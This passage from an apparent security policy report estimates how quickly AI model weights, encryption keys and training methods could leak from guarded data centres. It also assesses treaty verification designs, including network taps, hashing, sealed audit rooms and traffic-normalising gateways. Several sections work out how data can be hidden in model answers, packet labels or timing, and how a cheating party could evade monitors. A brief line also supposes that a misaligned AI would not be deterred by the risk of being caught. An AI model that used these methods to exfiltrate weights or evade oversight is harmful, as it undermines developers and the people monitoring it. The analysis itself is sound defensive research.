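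This calculation assumes that nothing stops the signals at the outer wall. In practice, many would fade within metres, so the thief would need hidden equipment elsewhere in the building to collect them and send them on. A second barrier around the whole building, with a combined limit of 5 kilobits per second, would bring the time back to three and a half years. But the defender would have to prove that limit separately, for the outer walls and all the pipes and power lines that leave the building.

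Without an outer barrier, each of the 100 pods would have to stay below 50 bits per second to keep the total below 5 kilobits per second. Because a weak signal's capacity falls in proportion to its power, this would take another 20 decibels of shielding or noise on every channel. Slow channels would also become important, because a magnetic signal of 40 bits per second, which is less than 1% of a 5-kilobit allowance, would use 80% of a 50-bit one.

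Side channels add to whatever leaks through the monitored cables. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, and whose checker limits a thief to 0.5% of it, can leak about 460 kilobits per second through its answers. One side channel of 5 kilobits per second would increase this by about 1%, but 100 of them would more than double it. Side channels matter more at a facility with a tight egress limit. Under a cap of 51 kilobits per second, a two-terabyte model would take ten years to steal, and another 500 kilobits per second through side channels would cut that to about 11 months.

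### Carrying the weights out

These limits don't apply to someone who carries the weights out on a drive. MIRI lists physical access as a channel but gives no rate for it. A person who takes five minutes to walk out with the 70-billion-weight model on a flash drive moves data at nearly 2 gigabits per second, more than 370,000 times the 5-kilobit limit. A larger drive could hold a two-terabyte model and take no longer to carry, so the size of the weights offers little protection.

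Hardware also leaves data centres for ordinary reasons. Technicians replace faulty drives, companies send servers away for repair, and inspectors may want to dismantle a rack elsewhere. Any of this equipment could contain weights unless someone reliably erases or destroys its storage first.

Encryption helps because a stolen drive is useless without the key. But a 256-bit key would leak in about a twentieth of a second at 5 kilobits per second, and in a little over six seconds through the magnetic channel at 40 bits per second. Anyone who can take an encrypted copy of the weights therefore needs only a slow channel to get the key as well.

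The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep encryption keys in dedicated hardware on the AI chips, where the rest of the server can't read them. The weights still have to be unencrypted while the chips use them, so the draft calls for tamper protection around the chips' computing cores and memory. This protection could erase the contents if somebody interfered. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable attacker with physical access to the hardware is unlikely soon, if ever. He would have monitors continuously record who enters and leaves and which devices they touch.

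Thiergart and colleagues would put a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance so nobody could slip in behind an authorised person. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort. Guards would have to respond to a break-in within five minutes wherever sensitive material was not locked away. An intruder with a drive that writes a gigabyte per second could copy the 70-billion-weight model in 70 seconds. The guards might therefore arrive after the copying was finished and would have to stop the intruder from leaving.

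Such measures can make theft much less likely, but they cannot set a limit in bits per second. Two employees may work together, or a guard may miss a small drive, and a single theft can release the whole file. A facility with well-tested bounds on its cables, radio emissions and sound would still have to rely on an estimate of how likely someone is to carry the weights out.

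## What leakage rate is low enough?

Even on the paths that a facility can measure and limit, a leakage rate means little until somebody sets it against a particular secret. The 5 kilobits per second that would take three and a half years to leak a 70-billion-weight model would leak its encryption key in a twentieth of a second. A rate is low enough if

leakage rate × period of value < effective size

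where the period of value is how long the secret stays worth stealing. The defender controls only the leakage rate. A thief can shrink the effective size, and the period of value depends largely on how fast everybody else's models improve.

### How far a thief can shrink a model

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight and often run them with eight or even four to save memory. They rarely go much further, because a model that serves customers has to be fast and accurate. A thief can compress the weights further, then repair the badly degraded model with some extra training.

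Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They compressed the smaller one, with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. After the same training, a model with random weights scored 25.6%, about what guessing among four answers would achieve, so the knowledge came from the compressed file rather than the added training.

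The team calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and reached only 65.5% at 3 bits. This model received a twentieth as much repair training, so we can't tell from the test whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair.

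The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, is for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its compressed weights stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits each, but the team did not run full tests of the compressed model's answers. Small errors in the weights don't guarantee good answers, so usable compression at this level may be possible but has not been established.

The table shows how long a model with 70 billion weights would take to leak at each level of compression.

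| Bits per weight | Evidence that the model still works | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Original file | 7 years |
| 8 | Common in commercial use | 3.5 years |
| 4 | Also in commercial use | 21 months |
| 1.15 | A 1.5-billion-weight model lost 1.6 points on MMLU | 6 months |
| 0.1 | Weights close to the originals, answers untested | 16 days |

The savings don't multiply, because a file with eight bits per weight is already half its original size. A thief who compresses that file to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it by a factor of about seven, not the 14 possible from the original. At a cap of 51 kilobits per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take ten years, but compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would cut that to less than nine months.

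Compression also gives the defender less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues modelled an attack on a service like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, in which the thief hides stolen data in answers to accounts it controls:

days to steal = compressed size ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

They assumed 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and that a tenth of the text's bits can carry stolen data. This gives the thief 4.8 billion bits a day. The full file would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, while a file compressed 32-fold would take about 188 days. If T is the number of days and the defender has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief on each of them, then

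chance of success = 0.999ᵀ

so compression raises the thief's chance from about 0.25% to 83%. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days.

These estimates are rough because the 0.1% is an assumption, 32-fold compression is slightly more than the team used in its MMLU tests, and the model leaves out the chance that somebody notices the hacked servers doing the compression. By the same formula, if an output check held the hidden share to 0.5% instead of 10%, the compressed theft by text would take about ten years and succeed about 2% of the time.

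### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights. In the first, they trained a model to be harder to compress, which made the compressed file only 3 to 10% larger. Even a 10% increase would lengthen a six-month theft by less than three weeks.

The second defence resembles Greenblatt's proposal to shuffle the model's units regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team rotated the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, then showed that a thief could largely undo the rotations with standard algebra. They recovered a single layer of a small model easily, but found it much harder to recover the whole model at once. The defence may therefore make a thief do extra work, but a designer shouldn't count on that when calculating a bound.

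Brown and colleagues preferred the third defence, a watermark hidden in the weights to record where and when the developer made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark doesn't slow the theft either, though a covert adversary might hesitate to steal a model that investigators could trace.

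### Is part of a model worth having?

People who calculate theft time usually assume that the thief gets nothing useful until the last bit arrives. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but don't test this. The assumption is reasonable for a thief who copies the file from beginning to end. A language model passes its input through every layer in turn, so a copy that lacks half the layers will not work without substantial repair.

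But a thief could also use half the data for a rough copy of the whole model. At 0.58 bits per weight, the 1.5-billion-weight model still scored 48.4%, keeping more than three-quarters of the lead over guessing that it had at 1.15 bits. A thief who expects to be interrupted would do better to take a rough copy first.

The thief may also have part of the model already. If a company built its model by adjusting one with public weights, only the adjustments are secret, and they may be much smaller than the full file. The effective size therefore depends on both the worst version a thief would still want and what the thief can get elsewhere.

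### Keys and encrypted copies

Encrypted weights are only as safe as their key. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking for ten years, a defender would have to limit total leakage across all channels to about one bit every two weeks. Even Cankaya's suggested budget for faulty results, at one tolerated fault a day, could allow the key to leak in less than nine months.

The limit would have to be lower still, because every leaked bit halves the number of keys left to try. A thief who had 200 of the 256 bits would need to guess only 56, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

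A bound of a few kilobits per second therefore doesn't protect the weights once a thief has an encrypted copy, such as an off-site backup, a faulty drive awaiting repair or one of the drives that carry large files under the draft SL5 standard. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

A defender can reduce the danger by encrypting each copy of the weights with its own key and destroying that key as soon as nobody needs the copy. A thief who kept the drive would then have no key left to find. But this works only if the key did not leak before it was destroyed, and a backup's key must be kept as long as the backup.

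A key can also be as long as the file it protects, as in a one-time pad. Such a key would take as long to leak as the weights themselves. But the company would then have two very large secret files to store and transport, and a thief who stole the drives holding both would have the weights regardless of the leakage rate.

### Training methods

Some of the most valuable secrets in AI are short. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights range from a prompt format explainable in a few sentences to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Even the large ones are small compared with model weights. A 50,000-line program with 40 characters per line would leak in under an hour at 5 kilobits per second.

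The value of an insight has little to do with its length. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, for example, that someone could have given away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a casual conversation at a party. They conclude that insights lack the natural "size defense" that protects weights.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only one model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who has the weights can also learn some of the methods that produced them.

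RAND relies on limiting what each person knows rather than on setting a leakage rate. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers could not work on insights remotely, their travel would be restricted, and living quarters would be provided on site. The 20 experts RAND consulted agreed that compartments were essential and that people were among the main risks, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth their drawbacks.

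These levels are claims about likelihood. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. A company can confine its weights to a few servers, but it can't confine what its researchers know without restricting the researchers themselves.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability without stealing anything that a leakage bound counts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it through ordinary customer accounts. Every answer the competitor receives is a genuine output of the model, so a seed-based check would pass it, and an egress limit has to be high enough to allow it.

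Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was alleging a total of nearly 200 million exchanges across five operations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek*. It attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The Alibaba campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day.

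The 151 million exchanges contained less data than a thief would need to copy the weights of a large model. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of answer and each token carried 1.4 bits, as in the compression study by Rinberg's group, the total was about 26 gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

Distillation doesn't produce an exact copy, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were. The figure of 151 million exchanges can't be converted into a particular fraction of a model.

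The evidence comes mainly from the accusers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar allegations about six Chinese companies and the models of several US developers. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that US developers also face accusations of training their own models on other people's work without permission.

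Defences against distillation mainly limit what a model reveals and to whom. According to Anthropic, distillers most want the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so the company normally shows customers only a summary of it. Some distillers got around this by disguising their requests, for example as translation work.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, these methods include a filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.

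These are Anthropic's own figures. A 90% cut in the campaign attributed to Alibaba would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the February total that the company called industrial in scale, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Distillers can also buy conversation logs from people with legitimate accounts, which no filter on suspicious customers would catch.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This could interfere with a seed-based output check, because the alterations would look like theft unless the company let the verification server reproduce them.

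Even a perfect guarantee that the weights won't leak would not stop outsiders from distilling a model that serves the public. Distillation is much harder if the model answers only its developer's staff.

### How long weights are worth stealing

Weights lose value as other developers' models catch up. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with public weights trailed the best closed models by about four months. A thief who needs three and a half years to steal a model will probably be able to download a better one for free long before finishing.

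Falling costs have a similar effect. If methods kept improving at the rate RAND cites, the computing needed to match a given model would fall about 38-fold in three and a half years. A training run that cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would then cost about $2 million, before any savings from better chips.

But using four months for every agreement would be risky. It is an average lag in general ability, and public models may trail by longer in a specialised skill such as finding software flaws. A thief may also want weights that are no longer the best, such as to study them for weaknesses, which would be useful for as long as the original model stays in service.

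The short lag may partly result from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy, and many leading Chinese models have public weights. If developers prevent distillation, the lag could grow and their weights would stay valuable for longer. An agreement that stopped everyone from training better models would also keep weights valuable for longer, because no newer model would make them obsolete.

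The highest acceptable rate is the effective size divided by the period of value. The table uses a period of four months if the weights lose value quickly and ten years if they lose it slowly.

| Model and compression | Limit for four months | Limit for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights at 1.15 bits | 7.7 kilobits per second | 255 bits per second |
| 70 billion weights at 0.1 bits | 665 bits per second | 22 bits per second |
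| One trillion weights at 1.15 bits | 109 kilobits per second | 3.6 kilobits per second |
| One trillion weights at 0.1 bits | 9.5 kilobits per second | 317 bits per second |

Each limit covers everything that leaves the facility, including hidden data in the model's answers and leaks from every pod. A total limit of 5 kilobits per second would protect the smaller model for four months at 1.15 bits per weight, but it is about 20 times too high to protect it for ten years. If a designer takes the untested figure of 0.1 bits per weight seriously, every limit needs to be more than ten times lower.

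### What a lower rate cannot buy

Once the rate multiplied by the period stays safely below the effective size, a thief confined to the bounded channels can't obtain a useful copy in time, however skilled they are. A full theft is then possible only if some assumption behind the bound is false. Perhaps the designer missed a fast channel, somebody bypassed a filter, or a technician carried out a drive. It follows that

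chance of full theft ≤ chance that at least one assumption fails

A leakage bound holds only if its assumptions do. The argument below rests on that definition rather than on measurements, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the bound depends on six independent assumptions, each with a 2% chance of failing while the weights are valuable. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Lowering the rate from 5 kilobits per second to 5 bits per second would not change that chance, so the money would be better spent on guards, inspections and the search for missed channels.

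A rate lower than the calculation requires is useful only if the calculation might be wrong. Thieves may learn to compress models better than the designer expected, so a rate ten or a hundred times lower may be justified. Cutting the rate beyond what any plausible improvement in compression would require does not make the weights safer.

An absolute guarantee can fail in the same ways, but it also depends on more assumptions, because it has to rule out leaks through heat, slow magnetic fields and every other channel that is safe to leave out of a bound. If four more assumptions each have a 2% chance of being false, the chance that the guarantee is false rises to about 18%.

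That doesn't make theft of the weights more likely. An unknown channel of 10 bits per second would make the guarantee false, but in four months it would carry only 0.13% of the 70-billion-weight model at 1.15 bits per weight. The weights would be about as safe as under a bound, though the owner would have paid more for a false guarantee.

The same channel would leak an entire 256-bit key in 26 seconds. Only a guarantee of zero leakage protects such a short secret from a thief inside the facility who can reach it. That guarantee may be achievable if the key never leaves a device simple enough for engineers to verify completely. But researchers remember training methods, and no proof about a machine can stop them from disclosing those methods in conversation, for example at a conference.

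## Can rival states check either claim without creating a new leak?

A company that caps its own outgoing data can inspect any of its hardware to check that the cap works. A rival government can't expect the same access, because its inspectors could copy what they find. If the United States and China signed an agreement, each would be the prover (the party under inspection) at its own data centres and the verifier at the other's.

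The verifier needs to know that nothing forbidden leaves the building. The prover already has the weights, so exfiltration here would mean sending a copy to a secret site where nobody can check how the prover uses it. The prover might also send out the results of undeclared work. But the prover needs assurance that the verifier won't steal from it, because the verifier's monitoring equipment could send the weights back to the verifier. Evidence detailed enough to prove what the chips were doing is also worth stealing. In his 2026 working paper for MIRI, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government that colludes with all its country's companies and has some of the best hackers in the world.

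### Why having to stay hidden favours the defender

Cankaya's design relies on an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. They studied covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. As Cankaya summarises their condition, such a party stays honest if

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose 20 times as much from being exposed as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over 5% is enough to deter it. The verifier therefore only has to make cheating risky, not impossible. A large theft takes many separate acts, any of which could expose the cheat.

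The same is true of tampering with equipment. If the prover has altered a fraction p of its devices and inspectors examine n devices at random, then

chance of finding at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the prover has altered 10% of the devices. Ten inspections have a 65% chance of finding at least one altered device, and 29 have a 95% chance. Those 29 inspections work about as well in a building with 100,000 devices as in one with 1,000. If the prover has altered only one device in 1,000, inspectors need to examine about 3,000 devices for the same 95% chance.

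The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered device when they examine one. If they miss half of the altered devices they examine, they need 59 inspections instead of 29.

Deterrence also fails if the gain is large enough. A state that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military lead might accept a high risk of exposure. A reader of Cankaya's online draft pointed out that both parties he considers are groups of people. A misaligned AI model, one whose aims differ from its developers', might not be deterred by the risk of being caught afterwards.

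### One request, from the cable to the verdict

When a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre, the question enters and the answer leaves through the same cable, which is fitted with a network tap. The tap receives both as part of one continuous stream, mixed with other customers' traffic, staff logins and file transfers. It doesn't separate them, because a device that only handles raw data can be much simpler and harder to hack.

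The tap divides the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, calculated from a piece of data. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same one. The tap sends the verifier only these hashes. It leaves out the time because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message, so each party notes when the hashes arrive.

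The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. If all the hashes match, the tap's bits contain no hidden message, because the traffic alone determines every bit of a correct hash. The prover then stores the traffic and a list of what each part contains.

Months later, the verifier may select this customer's part of the stream for an audit. It sends the relevant hashes through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the original traffic to the room, because a more innocent substitute would have a different hash.

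Cankaya would put at least three small computer clusters in the room. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, and reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answer. It then checks that the agreement allows this use of the model. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree on it. By default, the verdict reveals as little as possible, for example by repeating the hashes to show that they passed.

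If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the model's answer differs from the recorded one, the prover may have lied or a chip may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the parties investigate that too.

Storing the traffic lets the verifier audit old records with newer software, so a cheat has to evade detection by programs that nobody has written yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

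The hashes can reveal the data behind them if that data is easy to guess. Many services send answers one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up each hash it received. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing ten or more tokens together would prevent this.

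### Replacing trusted chips with glass

Nobody has an accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaws, so Cankaya avoids chips that both parties would have to trust. Each party trusts only its own computers. The components that both have to trust are mostly optical, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic to subvert. Inspectors can check the fused glass of a simple splitter under a microscope.

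A splitter lets the prover read the same bits as the verifier. But the verifier's tap could still hide information in the light's wavelength or timing. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own converter, which resends the bits as new light at times the prover chooses.

This could let the prover change the hashes before sending them on. A second splitter therefore returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent. Cankaya hasn't settled how a device that detects a mismatch could raise an alarm securely.

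Rerunning a large model also takes fast AI chips, which are far too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each party would have a small, simple computer supervise its fast chips. The small computer gives the chips the question but withholds the recorded answer, then compares their answer with the recorded one itself. A corrupted chip can't fake a match without access to the recorded answer, so it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

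### The gateway device

A tap copies traffic without changing it, so the prover could hide messages in details that a later audit can't check, such as the labels networks use to deliver packets. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway device that would overwrite these details as traffic passes through.

For example, a computer that opens a connection labels it with a port number, usually chosen from about 28,000. The choice can carry nearly 15 bits of hidden information. The gateway would replace the number with a random one and keep a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place.

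A party that supplied the random numbers alone could hide a message in them, so both parties would contribute. Each commits to a number before learning the other's, and the gateway combines the two. In the simplest case, each party picks 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if the picks match and 1 if they differ. If one party picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks.

The gateway would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, to remove any message hidden in their timing. The order of the packets matters even more, because the prover controls every outgoing connection and could encode a message in how it interleaves their packets. The gateway would therefore send a fixed number of packets from each connection in a fixed order.

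The complete device was still a concept when the paper appeared. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. But others have built similar parts. Germany's main stock exchange used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet labels and timing. In each case one party trusted the equipment, so neither tested whether it would work between two states that were both trying to subvert it.

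Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that specialists should then attack it. Cankaya also lists some basic open questions, including how to install the equipment securely and how to power it.

### The leaks that remain

Cankaya writes in his summary of his system that confidential data does not leave the facility, "not even in encrypted form". Read literally, that is an absolute guarantee, but he also describes how a little information could leave the sealed room.

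The verifier's cluster can leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, because the other clusters then disagree and nothing leaves the room. Cankaya's agreed fault budget limits how often this can happen before the parties investigate, so the system only bounds leakage.

The estimate of one bit per fault can be too low if the room handles many audits. With 1,000 audits and one allowed fault a day, the verifier's cluster can spoil any one of the audits or none, so it can send 1,001 possible messages, or about 10 bits a day. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 days instead of 256. The parties could limit the leak to one bit per fault by releasing a single combined verdict each day.

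The 70-billion-weight model, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, would take about 22 million years to leak at 10 bits a day. The sealed room therefore protects weights but not keys. The prover can reduce the risk to keys by supplying only those it no longer uses, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for the keys that decrypt recorded traffic. Even so, Cankaya thinks that practically no leakage to the verifier is tolerable, and that fewer than ten bits could matter. He hopes to make strict protection practical by keeping the room small, perhaps no more than three racks.

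The prover has larger channels at its disposal. Cankaya and colleagues estimated what it could still hide in traffic that passes through the gateway, for a data centre with 200,000 AI chips:

| Leak | Who could use it | Estimated rate | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate faults in the sealed room | Verifier | At least one bit per fault | Agreed budget of faults |
| Answers cut short and blamed on broken hardware | Prover | About 1 kilobit a day | Screening for unusual failure rates, or adding fake failures |
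| Choosing tokens within the tolerance for rounding errors | Prover | Up to 40 megabits per second | Reproducing answers exactly |

The estimate for broken hardware starts from the failure rate Meta reported for training its Llama 3 models, which implies about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, choosing where to break it off can convey about 13 bits, so 96 failures could leak a little over a kilobit a day. At that rate, leaking a compressed copy of the 70-billion-weight model would take more than 170,000 years. But a kilobit a day is enough for about a paragraph of compressed text, so the prover could still send out short results from secret work.

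A rate of 40 megabits per second is much more serious, because at that rate someone could copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This figure assumes that each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, that the prover controls every answer, and that each token can hide 0.1 bits, roughly what Rinberg's output check allows. Those are worst-case assumptions, but the rate is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits per second that MIRI treats as acceptable in its study of side channels.

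Exact reproduction would remove nearly all of this leak. The prover would have to record details such as the number of requests each chip was handling at once, so the auditors could repeat the calculation with the same rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with software that imitates an AI chip's rounding for a model with 4 billion weights. A reader of his online draft objected that one unpredictable component in a large system would prevent an exact match, and that freezing the whole system would slow everybody down. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for models that answer questions but not for training, and Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem.

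Cankaya's fallback for the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. The verifier's devices would then never touch the weights, so they couldn't leak them through deliberate faults. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a 13-billion-weight model's calculation over 2,048 tokens. If 100 of the 200,000 chips only produced proofs, they could cover about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, these proofs work with whole numbers and don't reproduce the chips' rounding, so they can't yet replace exact reproduction.

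### Telling a fault from a cheat

A failed audit may mean that the prover cheated, but it may also mean that a stray particle flipped a bit in memory or that the auditing software misjudged an unusual case. The agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but excusing failures too readily lets a prover pass off cheating as error. Cankaya mentions the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

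The verifier's ability to detect theft depends heavily on how often honest equipment fails an audit. In Cankaya's calculations, the 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day. A verifier that audits 10,000 of those requests checks one in 1.7 million. To smuggle out the compressed 70-billion-weight model by filling whole answers with encrypted weights, the prover would need about 9.5 million answers, at 500 tokens per answer and 17 bits per token. The verifier would expect to audit five or six of these, and would have only a 0.4% chance of missing them all. If honest equipment never failed, a single failed audit would expose the theft.

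Now suppose technical faults also make one honest answer a day fail its audit. If the prover spreads the theft over six weeks, the verifier gets about 48 failures instead of 42. An honest total would typically vary by six or seven anyway, so the verifier can't detect the theft by counting failures. It has to find out what caused each one, and an answer full of encrypted weights may look much like one that a faulty chip has garbled.

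Small secrets are even harder to protect by sampling. A 256-bit key fits in one answer, and the verifier has a 1 in 1.7 million chance of auditing that answer.

One reader of Cankaya's draft thought a clever cheat would stay within the normal range of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. The reader worried most about Cankaya's plan to have AI systems judge whether a customer's request broke the rules, because such judgements will often be wrong. The objection is strongest for rules about how people may use a model. A rule that the weights must stay in the building needs less judgement, since the auditors only have to check whether the declared calculation produced the data that left.

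Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it. They would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't say what the steps would be, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, suggests some. The verifier could ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question, and finally impose partial penalties.

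### Attacks rehearsed in secret

The argument from sampling depends on each check having some chance of detecting the cheat. A state that practises on its own copy of the verification system weakens this argument, because it may find an attack that the checks can't detect. If it does, p in the inspection formula is effectively zero, and so is the overall chance of detection, however many checks the verifier makes.

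Cankaya thinks an attack would still be difficult. Switching off a tap wouldn't be enough, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The prover would have to make the verifier's own hardware send believable false hashes while defeating every other layer of defence. It would also have to find a flaw that public testing had missed, in devices with very little to exploit.

This argument is reasonable for the taps, which run no software, but weaker for the sealed room, where the clusters have to run complicated programs. The defence there depends on the clusters not sharing a flaw, so Cankaya would build them from different hardware and software. A rehearsed attack might target people or supply chains instead, and he expects guards and random inspections to be the main defence against that.

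### Sites that nobody declared

The system covers only data centres the verifier knows about. A reader of Cankaya's draft argued that it fails if a government can work with its own companies to build a data centre in secret, and that the parties would need a trusted way to track AI chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of his design because he thought the solutions were more political than technical.

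Traffic between declared sites is also difficult to check, because training one model at several sites sends too much data between them to record affordably. Cankaya suggested tapping all the fibres between the sites but recording only a few at a time, so that the prover could never predict which ones the verifier was recording.

Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as one of four tasks. The verifier also has to confirm that the prover described its computing accurately, that this computing followed the rules, and that the declared chips did nothing else. A prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to get caught, so the weakest of the four checks largely determines the overall chance of detection. If the verifier would catch 99% of cheating at declared sites but only 20% of hidden sites, a prover that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site.

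They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually handle all four tasks:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Cankaya's design is closest to the network taps, but Cankaya thinks rival states should avoid having to trust the same chips. Baker and colleagues would instead have both sides vet a common device with a simple, public design, and scan or dismantle samples to confirm that nobody had added anything. They also describe a cluster, guarded by both sides, for analysing the prover's data. The verifier would secure the chips, while the prover would control the room around them and let out only an agreed amount of information. So their approach also allows a limited leak.

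Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, in order to find hidden sites. They focus on chips because thousands of them are much harder to hide than a file. Their methods are designed to detect thousands of chips working for months, so the verifier might discover a secret site running a smuggled model without learning how the weights got there.

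Having several layers helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the six has a 30% chance of revealing a violation. If they are independent, at least one will reveal it 88% of the time. But a state could restrict the secret to a few loyal people, which would weaken the whistleblower programmes, the interviews and the intelligence work at the same time. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall to 76%.

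The methods that rely on people need little new technology, so states could introduce them fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. A large project also gives many people the chance to report cheating. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Later projects could involve fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

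## What does each claim imply for an agreement that keeps weights in a facility?

A state that smuggled a model's weights to a secret site could run the model there without the agreement's restrictions. Several proposed agreements on AI would then fail, even if operators followed the rules at every declared data centre. To prevent this, negotiators could write either an absolute guarantee or a leakage bound into the treaty. Their choice affects what inspectors have to show, what counts as a breach, and what the parties can do when someone suspects a leak.

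### Agreements that depend on confinement

An agreement might restrict how people use a model, for example by forbidding its use in weapons design. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the verifier must then know about every running copy and confirm that each one has the agreed oversight. Confining the weights to a few monitored data centres would meet the first condition, because nobody can run a model without its weights. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. The security would have to hold against insiders working for the host country as well as foreign hackers.

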